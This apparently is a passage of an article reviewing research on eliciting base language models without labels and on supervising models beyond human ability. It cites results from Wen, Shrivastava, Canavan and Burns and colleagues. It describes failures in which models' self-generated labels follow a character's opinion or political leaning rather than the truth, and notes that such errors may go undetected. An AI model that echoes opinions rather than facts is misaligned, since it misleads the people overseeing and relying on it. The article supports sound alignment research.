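Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama base models. The models had to judge solutions to school mathematics problems and answers to TruthfulQA questions, choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, and identify which of two blog posts a man had written.

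| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | Labels from the search | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Chatbot answers | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | 77.0% |

Trained only on its own labels, the model came within about one point of the score achieved with correct labels. For chatbot answers, it did better than with human labels, but each of those labels came from one person, while the "correct" answer was the majority opinion of four people. The result shows that the model could predict a group's opinion better after learning from its own labels than after learning from individuals' labels, but not that its judgement was better than the group's.

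The gender task is the clearest case of a model exceeding the people available to supervise it. Five annotators were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs, give or take about ten points, while the model was right on about 80%. Human labels for the training examples were only 53.8% accurate, and prompting the model with them gave much worse results than the search did. But pre-training gives a model a lot of practice at this task, because knowing who is writing helps it predict the next word, while people rarely practise it. The model's advantage therefore shows hidden ability above the typical person's, though in a skill unlike most of the ones people want from an assistant.

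Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant this way. They had a base version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers, then trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning. On average, the resulting assistant scored as well as one trained with the human labels Anthropic uses in production. It scored higher in chat and safety but lower in mathematics and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that more answers were right.

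The search fails when nothing leads the model to the criterion that the labels should follow. To show this, the researchers invented a user who prefers any poem containing the word "sun". They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and the labels it found were no better than chance. A person could have conveyed the preference with a few labels. Anthropic's summary of the work describes such a preference as not "salient" to the model, and adds that the basic method can't handle long inputs because it has to fit many examples into one prompt.

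### A simpler method with similar results

In a follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that most of the gain doesn't need the search. Just putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap in performance between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. They closed 83% to 100% of the gap with a simple procedure in which the model labels some examples, the researchers remove contradictions, and the model uses the result as a prompt for labelling more.

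Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned anything from them except what the task looks like. This is stronger evidence of elicitation than the original result. It also shows that some of the starting scores were too low. Shrivastava and colleagues traced part of the problem to an extra space at the end of the original prompts, which Llama models handle badly. On the gender task, they measured about 75% accuracy without any examples, while Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. With the higher starting score, correct labels could add only about three points.

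They had trouble reproducing the search itself. With the published code, label accuracy on chatbot answers rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test. Its rules for contradictions came from the correct labels, so the search received hints about which answers belonged together. If one false answer was obvious, the rules could force the right label onto the others. This weakens the 90.9% score as evidence that a base model can separate truth from popular misconceptions by itself.

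Label-free training also fell behind training on correct labels when there was more data. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points. The simple label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and sometimes collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger training runs teach the model something new, and that labels from the model itself can't do this.

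### When the most coherent labels are not the true ones

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains mathematically how requiring coherence can replace labels, by using unlabelled examples to narrow down a model's possible answers. But a false belief can be as coherent as a true one. Someone who believes in a conspiracy theory, for example, can label a long list of claims very predictably. A method that looks for coherence therefore needs something else to make it favor the truth over other patterns the model has learned well.

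Canavan and colleagues built tests in which such a pattern competes with the truth. One test used public statements that fact-checkers had rated and that were also labeled by political leaning. Accuracy and leaning were unrelated in this dataset. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, the labels from almost every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions combined many probes of one type.

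In another test, the researchers paired right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and added a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that a person's opinion stands out to the model more than punctuation or grammar does. If so, the method may find somebody's opinion instead of the truth, which is the same failure as copying a supervisor, even though the method was given no labels.

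The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what people ought to do, which have no agreed right answer. Many methods could separate right solutions from wrong ones, but they scored the political claims almost as confidently. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the search by Wen and colleagues to moral judgements. These also lack an agreed answer key, so a high benchmark score can only mean that the model agrees with the people who made the benchmark.

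These results don't refute the original experiments. Canavan and colleagues replaced the full search with a method that needs less compute, didn't fine-tune the models, and required answers without written reasoning. Political leaning and one character's opinion also differ from a mistake that most people share. TruthfulQA would be a natural test for such mistakes, but only if the rules for identifying contradictions don't depend on the correct labels.

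### Answers that nobody can check

In all of these experiments, the researchers could compare the model with an answer key or a set of human preferences, so they could tell when it had copied its supervisor or when a coherent set of labels reflected politics instead of facts. Canavan and colleagues warn that without an answer key, such a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm. The hardest case is a task whose answer no person or program can check, such as making a plan whose effects will take decades to appear.

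One proposal is to train a model on easy questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that it will apply the same standard to hard ones. The evidence is mixed. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. This improved the models' overall performance, but on puzzles rated above 2000 it did not help and sometimes made them slightly worse. Canavan and colleagues had more success with a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the score was only 0.67.

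Burns and colleagues suggest having children aged about eight supervise the strongest current models, which would replace the small model's errors with human ones. Adults could still check the answers, so this would test whether students copy human errors but not whether they can go beyond every human judge. Forecasting would come closer to testing that, because nobody can check a prediction about next year's events during training, but the answer arrives later. Researchers could train one copy of a model on ordinary people's forecasts and another on the model's own most coherent forecasts, then compare both with the best human forecasters once the outcomes are known. This would still leave out questions whose answers never become known.
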